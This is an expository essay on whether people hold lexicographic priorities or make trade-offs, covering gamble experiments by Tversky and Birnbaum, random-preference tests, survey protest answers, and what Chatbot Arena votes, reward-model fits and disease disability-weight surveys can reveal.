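Tversky devised five gambles to look for such cycles in real choices. They ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step lowering the prize by 25 cents and raising the chance of winning by 1 in 24. He showed the chances only as the shaded part of a disc, where a difference of 1 in 24 is hard to see. A student who ignored such small differences would choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and last.

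Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers suggested intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student took the larger prize in 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of those between the two gambles at the ends of the range. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the neighbouring pairs alone would have predicted 99.7% for the end pair. Six of the eight students had majority preferences that formed a cycle, and for five of them Tversky judged the violation of transitivity statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

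The cycles depended on how much the gambles differed in prizes and chances. Tversky gave 36 other students the original gambles and two altered series. Thirteen students showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, eight when the prizes differed by less, and six when the chances differed by more.

He found a similar pattern when students chose between imaginary college applicants, described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He again selected the students who seemed likely to produce cycles, this time 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' descriptions to fit the differences each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants formed a cycle. The best-fitting lexicographic semiorders predicted 30%, and the best-fitting transitive preferences 20%. Transitive preferences still predict some cycles because people occasionally choose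 inconsistently.

However, a cycle does not show that someone refuses to make trade-offs. In Tversky's *additive difference model*, a judge assesses the difference between two options on each attribute separately and then adds up the results. Suppose a lead of d hours of friendship counts for d², and a lead of d hours of comfort counts for 0.75d. Let A be no friendship and four hours of comfort, B one hour of friendship and two of comfort, and C two hours of friendship and no comfort. A beats B by 1.5 to 1, and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by 4 to 3. The judge trades friendship against comfort in every comparison, and a large enough lead in comfort would outweigh any lead in friendship.

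Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, the judge's preferences in this model are transitive everywhere only if each difference counts in exact proportion to its size (measured on the judge's own scale of value). So cycles are evidence against a single score for each option, but either a priority or an unusual way of making trade-offs could produce them.

### Holding the decisive attribute fixed

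The best-known recent rule of this type is the *priority heuristic*, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006 as a description of how people choose between gambles. For gambles with two possible prizes, it works as follows:

1. Compare the lower prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, rounded to a number such as 10, 20 or 50, choose the gamble with the better one.
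2. Otherwise, compare the chances of winning the higher prize. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the better chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the largest prize.

Birnbaum tested this rule and a much wider family of rules, in which people may consider the attributes in any order and use any thresholds. All these rules imply priority dominance, which means that when the highest-priority attribute determines a choice, the other attributes have no effect on it.

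He offered students the choice described earlier, between a gamble with a 10% chance of $98 and otherwise $20, and one with a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Most preferred the first gamble, perhaps because it guaranteed at least $20. In a second choice, he kept the $20 but cut the first gamble's higher prize to $22 and raised the second gamble's chance of winning $100 to 99%. If students had chosen the first gamble because the guarantee had priority, they should have chosen it again, but hardly anyone did.

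Other people might give priority to the chance of winning or to the largest prize, so Birnbaum ran a similar test for each. Each percentage in the table is the estimated share of the 238 students who truly preferred the gamble with the stated advantage, after the true-and-error model removes careless answers.

| Advantage held fixed | First choice | After the other attributes changed |
|---|---|---|
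| Lower prize of $20 instead of $0 | 93% | 10% |
| 90% chance of the higher prize instead of 10% | 86% | 6% |
| Higher prize of $100 instead of $60 | 95% | 6% |

These group figures could hide a minority who follow a lexicographic rule, so the answers of individual students are more informative. Each student answered eight questions twice, including the six in these tests. Of the 119 students who gave the same eight answers both times, 96 reversed their preference in all three tests. Only 15 matched any of the 480 combinations of order and thresholds that Birnbaum considered, and four of those 15 students matched the priority heuristic.

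Birnbaum had predicted the pattern in those 96 students' choices with his own *transfer of attention exchange* (TAX) model. It values a gamble at a weighted average of its prizes and, for the typical student, shifts some weight from the better prize to the worse. With settings from earlier studies, the model values the two gambles in the original choice at about $29 and $12, and those in the altered choice at about $20 and $64. Other theories that combine prizes and chances would also predict the reversals, so the results support trade-offs in general more than this formula.

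### Two small changes at once

Birnbaum next tests whether people add up separate advantages. Suppose that improving either of two attributes of a gamble alone does not change someone's choice. If that person follows a lexicographic semiorder, improving both together should not change it either. If the choice changes only when both improve, he calls this *integration*.

Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008), in *Dimension integration*, ran this test with 260 students. In one series, the students chose between a safe option worth about $50 and a coin toss with the following prizes:

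| Prizes in the coin toss | Share choosing the safe option |
|---|---|
| $60 or nothing | 89% |
| $60 or $30 | 75% |
| $95 or nothing | 72% |
| $95 or $30 | 29% |

A large majority still chose the safe option when only the worse prize rose to $30 or only the better prize rose to $95. When both rose, most students chose the coin toss. No single lexicographic semiorder allows this pattern. For example, someone who compares the worse prizes first and ignores a gap of $20 would switch to the coin toss when the worse prize alone rose to $30, because they would then choose by the better prize.

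The results also count against the idea that people switch between several lexicographic rules, even from one question to the next. Anyone following such a rule who responds to both improvements together would also respond to at least one of them alone, so the combined effect can be no larger than the sum of the separate effects. The separate effects were 14 and 17 percentage points, so the share choosing the safe option should have stayed at 58% or higher, apart from chance, but it fell to 29%. In a second series with other prizes, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 68%, and the share fell to 19%.

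Using the true-and-error model, Birnbaum and LaCroix estimated that 52% of the students in the first series and 80% in the second truly needed both improvements to switch. An estimated 41% in the first series and 15% in the second had patterns that some lexicographic rule could produce. The same students answered both series, and a person with a fixed lexicographic rule would have to match one of these patterns each time, so 15% is the better upper limit on the share of students who used such a rule. Even that is probably too high, because a cautious person who makes trade-offs could also choose the safe option every time.

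Birnbaum's own earlier test, with 242 students, gave a less clear result for the two prizes. Ninety-two students switched only when both prizes improved, while 118 fitted some lexicographic rule. Birnbaum and LaCroix chose better prizes and asked each question twice, which let them estimate how much of the earlier pattern came from error. Birnbaum's tests that paired the chance of winning with each prize were clearer. In those, 99 and 104 of the 242 students switched only when both attributes improved, while 8 and 62 followed the priority heuristic.

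Integration is strong evidence against a lexicographic rule but is compatible with a weaker discontinuous priority. Suppose an hour of friendship is worth 5, and comfort and music each follow the earlier halving figures, with a first hour worth 2 and a limit of 4. No amount of either comfort or music alone can outweigh the hour of friendship, but two hours of each are together worth 3 + 3 = 6, which is more than 5. A researcher who saw this reversal could reject a lexicographic order with friendship above the other two goods, even though the judge would still prefer the hour of friendship to any amount of comfort alone.

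### Changing what both options share

A lexicographic judge also ignores anything that is the same in both options. Birnbaum tested this with 153 students, using two gambles that always had the same chance of the higher prize. One paid $95 or $5, and the other paid $55 or $20. As the shared chance of the higher prize rose, fewer students chose the second, safer gamble:

| Chance of the higher prize in both gambles | Share choosing the safer gamble |
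|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 17% |

Birnbaum calls this *interaction*. It makes sense if people multiply prizes by something like their chances, since a better top prize matters little when it is very unlikely. In a follow-up with 231 other students, 91% preferred $30 in cash to a 10% chance of $100, 41% preferred it to a 50% chance, and 11% preferred it to a 90% chance. The priority heuristic predicts that most people will choose the cash each time, because the gambles' lower prize is always zero.

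The interaction test is less informative than the other two for goods such as friendship and comfort. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts, adding the same amount of music to both options changes nothing, just as under a lexicographic rule. This holds even if the judge would trade any good for any other, so finding no interaction would not be evidence of priority.

Birnbaum's fourth study tested for cycles by having 266 students choose between pairs of three gambles: a 70% chance of $100, a 78% chance of $50 and an 85% chance of $25. The priority heuristic ignores differences of seven or eight percentage points, so it predicts that people will choose $100 over $50 and $50 over $25. It doesn't ignore the 15-point difference between the first and last gambles, so it predicts that people will choose the 85% chance of $25 over the 70% chance of $100. In that choice, 84% of the students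 preferred the chance of $100. Eighteen students produced the predicted cycle in this series and nine in a nearly identical one, but none produced it in both.

Cycles were rare even with gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reports that *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) used Tversky's original gambles and a version with prizes 100 times as large. Cycles were most common when pie charts showed the chances without numbers, but only 14 of 361 people in that condition gave the predicted cycle twice.

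These results count against thresholds of the size the priority heuristic assumes, but they don't count against a plain lexicographic order, which is transitive. Someone who always gave priority to the chance of winning, however small the difference, would pass every test of transitivity. Priority dominance and integration are better tests of whether anything can compensate for a loss in the highest-priority attribute.

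### Replies and random preferences

Brandstätter and his colleagues had noticed that their heuristic predicts badly when one gamble's expected value, its average payout, is more than twice the other's. Perhaps people take the much better gamble when there is one, and use the heuristic for closer choices. This would explain the choice of the near-certain $100 in Birnbaum's test of priority dominance, but not the results of Birnbaum and LaCroix, because the coin toss between $95 and $30 is worth $62.50 on average, only 25% more than the safe option. The proposal also fits poorly with the view that people avoid trade-offs, because calculating an expected value means multiplying prizes by their chances and adding the results.

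A different repair is to change the threshold. Birnbaum and LaCroix found that the majority choices in both of their series fit a version of the heuristic in which the gap between the worse prizes must reach 44% of the largest prize, after rounding, instead of 10%. They doubted that the heuristic's proponents would accept this, since they derive the 10% from our base-ten number system. Such a threshold also allows a trade-off, because a large enough largest prize can compensate for a worse guarantee. For example, a $20 gap between the worse prizes decides the choice when the largest prize is $60 but not when it is $95.

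One reviewer objected that Birnbaum's first three studies were unfair because they could refute lexicographic rules but could not refute his own model in favour of those rules. He replied that this asymmetry follows from the theories themselves. With free parameters, his model can produce the choices in those studies that lexicographic rules produce, as well as others that they cannot. In the fourth study, a systematic cycle would have refuted his model.

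Brandstätter and his colleagues also based much of their original case for the heuristic on majority choices, arguing that it predicted more of them in published studies than rival theories did. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that a rule could match every majority choice in a group even if no member followed it.

The same problem can arise within one person. Regenwetter and his co-authors imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Her rankings of the places on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she has a transitive ranking every day.

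They therefore use a test that allows preferences to change at random, as long as each momentary ranking is transitive. For any three options, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the exceptions cover at most 20% of occasions, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The professor passes because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ is exactly 1, the limit. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70% fails, even though her majority choices look transitive.

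The observed choices broke this test's limits in 12 of 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. The violation was statistically significant in only four sets, and chance alone would produce about five. Tversky's own results are also weaker than they first appeared. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, using the correct statistical distribution, left only one of his students with a significant violation. A later Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out random preferences as a possible explanation.

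Allowing for random preferences thus removes much of the evidence for cycles, which was one of the main reasons for believing in lexicographic semiorders, but it does not refute the semiorders. In *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences*, Guo (2018) compared 26 models on data from three experiments, including Tversky's. Models in which people switch at random between lexicographic semiorders fitted the data fairly well, as did models in which they switch between transitive rankings. The best model also seemed to differ between people and between sets of gambles.

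A random mixture of lexicographic rules can easily fit data from Tversky's series, because every step that improves the chance of winning also lowers the prize, so the data cannot show whether two small improvements add up. Birnbaum and LaCroix could still reject such a mixture because their coin-toss experiment, which improved each prize alone and then both together, was a much harder test.

### From small prizes to protected values

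A person could make trade-offs throughout these experiments and still refuse to sell a friendship at any price. The attributes in the experiments are the chances and sizes of money prizes, which matter only as ways of getting money. Nobody thinks a guaranteed $20 belongs to a higher order of value than a chance of $100. The largest prizes in Birnbaum's four studies were $200, most students had little or no chance of being paid, and they had no reason to feel that accepting a trade would betray anyone.

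The results do bear on a different explanation of such refusals, that people follow lexicographic rules out of habit because weighing things up takes too much effort. If most people made simple choices this way, it should have shown up with gambles. Birnbaum and LaCroix's upper limit of about 15% suggests that a firm habit of this kind is uncommon among students who compare two short descriptions. If 40% of people in an equally simple survey refused every trade, habit alone would be an unlikely explanation. People could take more shortcuts in a long survey with many attributes, as they may have done in the smartphone rankings.

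Protected values, which people call absolute, are closer to what Mill had in mind. But Baron and Leshner found that some people stop treating a value as absolute when the harm is smaller or less likely. This is evidence against a lexicographic order, but it is consistent with weak superiority.

Some people who refuse to trade a good for money may be following a rule about actions rather than ranking goods. Suppose that clearing one hectare of old forest would save ten similar hectares from fire. A person who gives forest lexical priority should agree to the clearing, because it leaves more forest. A person who believes that one must never destroy old forest will refuse, and may have no view about how much forest is worth. Both would reject every offer of money, so a survey that offers only money cannot distinguish them.

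### When a respondent refuses every offer

Protest responses are a further problem in environmental surveys, as they are in travel surveys, where some people reject every toll road. In the migratory bird survey, about a quarter of the responses either named no sum or were zeros that the researchers interpreted as protests.

People who say they would pay nothing and people who name no sum are both hard to classify. Someone who would pay nothing appears to rank money above birds, but she may only think that the companies responsible should pay. Someone who names no sum may value the birds above any amount of money, or may not know what to write. Leaving out these answers makes sense when estimating an average payment. It is a mistake when trying to detect a priority, because it removes the people most likely to have one before anyone has asked why they refused.

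Researchers can raise the question more starkly in health surveys with a *person trade-off*, in which respondents say how many people they would have to help in one way to do as much good as helping a single person in another. Suppose a respondent says that no number of cured headaches would be as good as saving one life. She may give lives priority over headaches. She may also object to deciding who lives by arithmetic, or have stopped reading the numbers once she saw that a life was at stake.

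The researcher could distinguish between these explanations by asking her to choose between saving one life and saving ten, then between two programmes that each save one life but cure different numbers of headaches, and finally between saving a life and preventing many cases of a severe disability.

| Reason for the first answer | One life or ten | Same lives, more headaches cured | A life or many severe disabilities |
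|---|---|---|---|
| Lives have priority over all other health benefits | Ten | The programme that cures more | The life |
| Lives have priority over headaches only | Ten | The programme that cures more | Depends on the number |
| Objection to comparing people by numbers | May refuse to choose | The programme that cures more, or a refusal | May refuse to choose |
| Habit of looking only at lives | Ten | Either, at random | The life |

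The question with equal lives is the most useful for detecting a habit, as it was for raters who ignore comfort. The question about severe disability is useful because many people who would never trade a life for headaches might trade one for enough cases of paralysis. If they would also trade one case of paralysis for some number of headaches, the sequence argument applies to them, and they must either trade a life for enough headaches or violate independence.

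A respondent who has just refused to trade may answer the follow-up questions so as to appear consistent, so the researcher could give those questions to a separate group, or ask them first for half the respondents. A respondent may also use the rule of thumb that Voorhoeve and colleagues found, picking the larger number of people whenever two harms seem similar. She would then trade a life for enough cases of paralysis without having compared how bad the two harms are, so her answer would be poor evidence that she gives lives no priority.

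## Could existing large sets of comparisons show such a priority?

The experiments on gambles had at most a few hundred participants each. Developers of language models have collected far more pairwise comparisons to train reward models, as have health researchers to measure how bad different illnesses are. Such data could reveal a priority only if they compared a fixed amount of a higher good with widely varying amounts of a lower one and showed which answers came from the same person.

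### Votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. One public file of its votes holds 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Each record includes the question, both answers, the models' names and the vote, which can be a tie. It doesn't include the voter's identity or the strength of the preference. Visitors write their own questions, so each pair of answers normally has only one judge.

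Training data usually contain even less, only a context, a winner and a loser. Some developers also combine several raters' votes into one label before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many well-known systems keep only the majority's choice. The resulting label is the same for a 55% majority as for a unanimous vote.

Nobody controlled how much of each good the Arena answers contained, so one answer may be more accurate than another and also longer, more polite and better organised. A researcher could count errors and words afterwards, but would rarely find versions of the same answer that have one error and offer ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much useful detail. An answer must also be short enough to read, which limits how much of a lower-priority good it can offer.

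These data can still show whether any set of scores fits the votes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tested this after leaving out ties (31% of the votes) and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores can reproduce variation in log-odds that runs around closed loops, and this made up 4.2% of the total variation. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty.

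The misfit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), although it was small and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. But it is not evidence of a priority, because the options were whole models and the votes pooled different questions and voters. One model may be better at programming and another at poetry, which can produce loops even if every voter has consistent preferences.

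### What a fit recovers when no scores are right

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores reproduce the choice probabilities, fitting the Bradley-Terry model minimises the average distance between the true and predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the researcher asked about most often.

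This can hide a majority's priority. Suppose 60% of raters choose an hour with a friend over 1,000 hours of comfort, and the same 60% choose it over 10 hours. Between the two amounts of comfort, 88% of raters choose the larger. If all three comparisons are equally common, the fit gives these results:

| Option | Average share of wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of comfort | 64% | 1.10 |
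| An hour with a friend | 60% | 0.99 |
| 10 hours of comfort | 26% | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that 53% of raters will choose the 1,000 hours over the friend, although 60% choose the friend. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* has an example with nearly the same percentages, in which uneven attention causes the mistake. Here the mistake can occur even when raters are fully attentive, because they choose the large amount of comfort over the small amount so often that the model scores it above the friend.

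Halpern and colleagues explain why the order changes. With unlimited data and a separate score for every option, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn competitor, which is Borda's voting rule. This rule can rank an option that wins every direct contest below one that wins some contests by larger margins. If the researcher asked about the friend and the 1,000 hours twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the fit would put the friend first.

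A reward model that scores responses by adding up weighted features must use the same weights for every comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first, because the weights must also fit other comparisons. If a reward model scores a large amount of comfort above friendship, that is therefore weak evidence that any rater would prefer the comfort.

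A perfect fit is also weak evidence of trade-offs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some Bradley-Terry score always fits if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. Developers can meet this condition by using one program to write the winning responses and another to write the losing ones. If the first program produces a response four times as often as the second, that response gets a score of about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. This score measures a difference between the two programs, and it can arise without any rater weighing one good against another.

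### Who is behind a split vote

An even split between an hour with a friend and 10,000 hours of comfort could come from raters who waver, from a divided group, or from raters who cannot rank the two options and have to guess. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many a researcher collects. Repeated questions and a "can't say" option can:

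| Explanation of the even split | Two raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers | Share choosing "can't say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can rank the options | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In their model, each rater has an average answer to a question, where +1 means always choosing the friend and −1 always choosing the comfort. Lasting disagreement is the variance of these averages across raters. It equals twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater changes their answer when asked again. In the second row this is 2 × (50% − 0%) = 1, the largest possible value, and in the other two rows it is zero. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and they assume that raters without a preference are equally likely to choose either option.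 If such raters tend to pick the option that mentions a friend, forced choices are even harder to interpret.

The Arena file allows ties, so it has something like the last column. But a tie could mean that two responses are equally good or that they are hard to compare. The file also lacks voter identities, so it can't be used to fill in the column on repeated answers.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, the share of raters belonging to each hidden type can be recovered from two comparisons per rater or, in another model, from questions that ask for the best of three responses. Finding hidden types may therefore not require the rankings of three or more options that Raheja and Pochhi call for. Recording which rater made each comparison may be as useful as asking about more than two options at a time.

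However, the result about two comparisons assumes that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known features. If one feature is hours of friendship and another is hours of comfort, this assumption gives every rater who values both a finite exchange rate between them. The method could show how exchange rates vary among raters, but not whether some raters have no finite rate.

### Raters who overlook the lower good

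A rater may also refuse every trade because she never notices how much comfort is on offer. In the model of attention and defaults from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice are

log-odds = default + attention × difference in considered value

A researcher can propose any considered values, meaning values on reflection, and some set of defaults will make them fit the choices exactly, however many comparisons there are.

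The steep trader from the amount test values 5,000 hours of comfort as much as an hour with a friend. On reflection, she prefers 10,000 hours of comfort to the hour with a friend by 5 points of log-odds. But if she skims the question and chooses mainly because she sees the word "friend", her attention to the difference is zero and her default favours the friend by 5 points. She then chooses the friend 99.3% of the time at every amount of comfort, just as a rater who gives comfort no weight would.

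Offering the same friendship on both sides does not always solve the problem. With nothing else to compare, the trader may read the number of hours after all. She then looks like someone with a lexicographic rule:

| Rater | Friend chosen over 10,000 hours of comfort | 10,000 hours chosen over 1,000, with equal friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Steep trader who reads everything | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Steep trader who never notices comfort | 99.3% | 50% |
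| No weight on comfort | 99.3% | 50% |
| Steep trader who notices comfort only when friendship is equal | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| Lexicographic rule, 1% error | 99% | 99% |

To tell the last two raters apart, the researcher has to change what the raters notice, for example by having them type in the number of hours before choosing. The trader would then switch to comfort, while a rater who gives friendship priority would keep choosing the friend.

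Response times may show how hard a choice was. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer the better bar was, but the time taken revealed a little. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A fast answer is ambiguous evidence of priority, though, because a lexicographic rater doesn't need to look at comfort once friendship has settled the choice, and so may answer as quickly as someone who overlooked comfort.

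Low attention also makes data less informative. If the difference between two options shifts the log-odds by 0.1, a researcher needs at least 324 answers to learn, with at most a 5% chance of error, which one a rater would prefer on reflection. If the rater is half as attentive, the minimum rises to about 1,300.

### Weighing illnesses against deaths

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with illness, with each year of illness multiplied by a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the first large set of weights came from ten health experts, who judged 483 conditions, largely using person trade-offs.

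The 2010 round used an easier question, described in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different states of health and said which person was healthier. The survey reached 30,230 people in 167 countries. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reports a repeat of the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden with 255 conditions. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) covers 37,318 people in Japan and 231 conditions.

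The easier question leaves out the numbers that a test of priority needs. Each option is one person with one condition, so the answers can't show whether enough cases of mild anaemia would outweigh one case of severe multiple sclerosis. Some versions of the survey said the conditions lasted a week, and others said they lasted for life. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) found in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* that answers to the two versions were almost the same (a correlation of 0.981). But both people in a question were ill for the same length of time, so respondents never had to compare a long mild illness with a short severe one.

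Respondents also judge who is healthier, not whose life is better or whom one should help, so even a clear priority in their answers would concern only health.

Haagsma and colleagues showed about 2,100 respondents the same pair in their first and fifteenth comparisons, and roughly three-quarters of them gave the same answer. If the error rate is the same for every pair, the true-and-error model implies that about 15% of answers were errors. But 255 conditions form 32,385 possible pairs, so there are far too few repeats to estimate errors and true preferences for any one pair.

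### Where the weights assume continuity

The researchers turn the answers into scores by probit regression, which is Thurstone's model with one number for each condition. This step does not exclude a priority, because scores can represent any consistent ranking of the 255 conditions. The assumption that rules out a priority comes in when they convert the scores into weights.

Haagsma and colleagues used a scale on which every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.004, so one year of life lost counts as much as 250 years lived with mild anaemia. The scale cannot represent the view that no amount of mild anaemia is as bad as a death, because that view would require a weight of zero for mild anaemia in any comparison with deaths.

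The study then adds up cases, counting each in full however many there are. This is the independence assumption from the sequence argument, and it also rules out saturating value. If mild anaemia has a positive weight, enough cases of it must outweigh any number of deaths. Because the comparisons were between individual patients, they could not have contradicted this.

A second kind of question could have contradicted it in part. Respondents compare a programme that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths with one that prevented 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness, and say which produced the greater health benefit. This is an amount test with lives as the higher good. Dividing 1,000 by a condition's weight gives the number of cases that should balance the deaths:

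| Lifelong condition | Weight | Cases that balance 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.677 | about 1,500 |
| Severe hearing loss | 0.152 | about 6,600 |
| Moderate hearing loss | 0.037 | about 27,000 |
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 | 250,000 |

For any condition with a weight below 0.1, even the largest offer is too small to outweigh the 1,000 lives for a respondent who trades at exactly the published rate. That respondent would choose the lives every time, as would someone who gives lives absolute priority. The offers can distinguish these two respondents only for more serious conditions, for which such a priority is least plausible.

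In the European survey, the answers depended little on the numbers offered. Between the smallest and largest offers, the share choosing the second programme rose by 12 percentage points among people with little education, 16 in the middle group and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made little difference. Haagsma and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with many people answering at random.

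Firm but opposed views could produce the same pattern. Suppose 84% of respondents guess, and the remaining 16% switch from the first programme to the second as the number of cases rises. The share choosing the second programme rises from 42% to 58%, as it would if 42% always chose the programme that saved lives, 42% always chose the one with the larger number of cases, and 16% switched. Neither firm group would respond to the severity of the illness. Asking the same question twice would distinguish the two populations, because 42% of the first would change their answers and, apart from slips, nobody in the second would.

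Random answering is still a likely explanation for much of the flatness. Responses to the same kind of question in the 2010 study varied more with the numbers and the severity. That study's online respondents probably read more carefully, since they had volunteered and 93% had a higher education, compared with 25% in the European survey.

Haagsma and colleagues set their scale by matching their scores to the 2010 weights rather than by using these answers. They say that their study adds no new information on trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions. The exchange rate of 250 years of mild anaemia for one year of life therefore depends on the earlier scale, and no answer in the European survey could have overturned it.

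### The smallest useful changes

Chatbot Arena could give each visitor an anonymous code and mix a few prepared comparisons in with the ordinary ones. For example, visitors could choose between an assistant that never reveals their private messages and one that reveals one message but saves them k hours of work. These comparisons would use short descriptions, so the limit on answer length would not restrict k, which could be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Another could offer two assistants that both keep messages private but save different amounts of time.

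Asking each question twice makes 12 comparisons per visitor, so 300 visitors would provide 3,600, about 6% as many as the existing file contains. Visitors should have a "can't say" option and type in the number of hours before voting. If none of the 300 chose the less private assistant at 10,000 hours, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% for the share of such choices at that amount.

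The disease survey needs larger numbers of cases in its questions about programmes. For mild anaemia, it could ask people to choose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 cases, and ask each question twice. It should also compare two programmes that prevent the same number of deaths but different numbers of cases, to identify people who ignore anaemia altogether. Interviewers may have to ask the questions in person, because the online sample barely responded to a nearly sevenfold increase. Suppose someone prefers to prevent more cases when the deaths are equal, but twice chooses to prevent 1,000 deaths rather than a million cases. That person would be turning down four times as many cases as would balance 1,000 deaths at the published weight.
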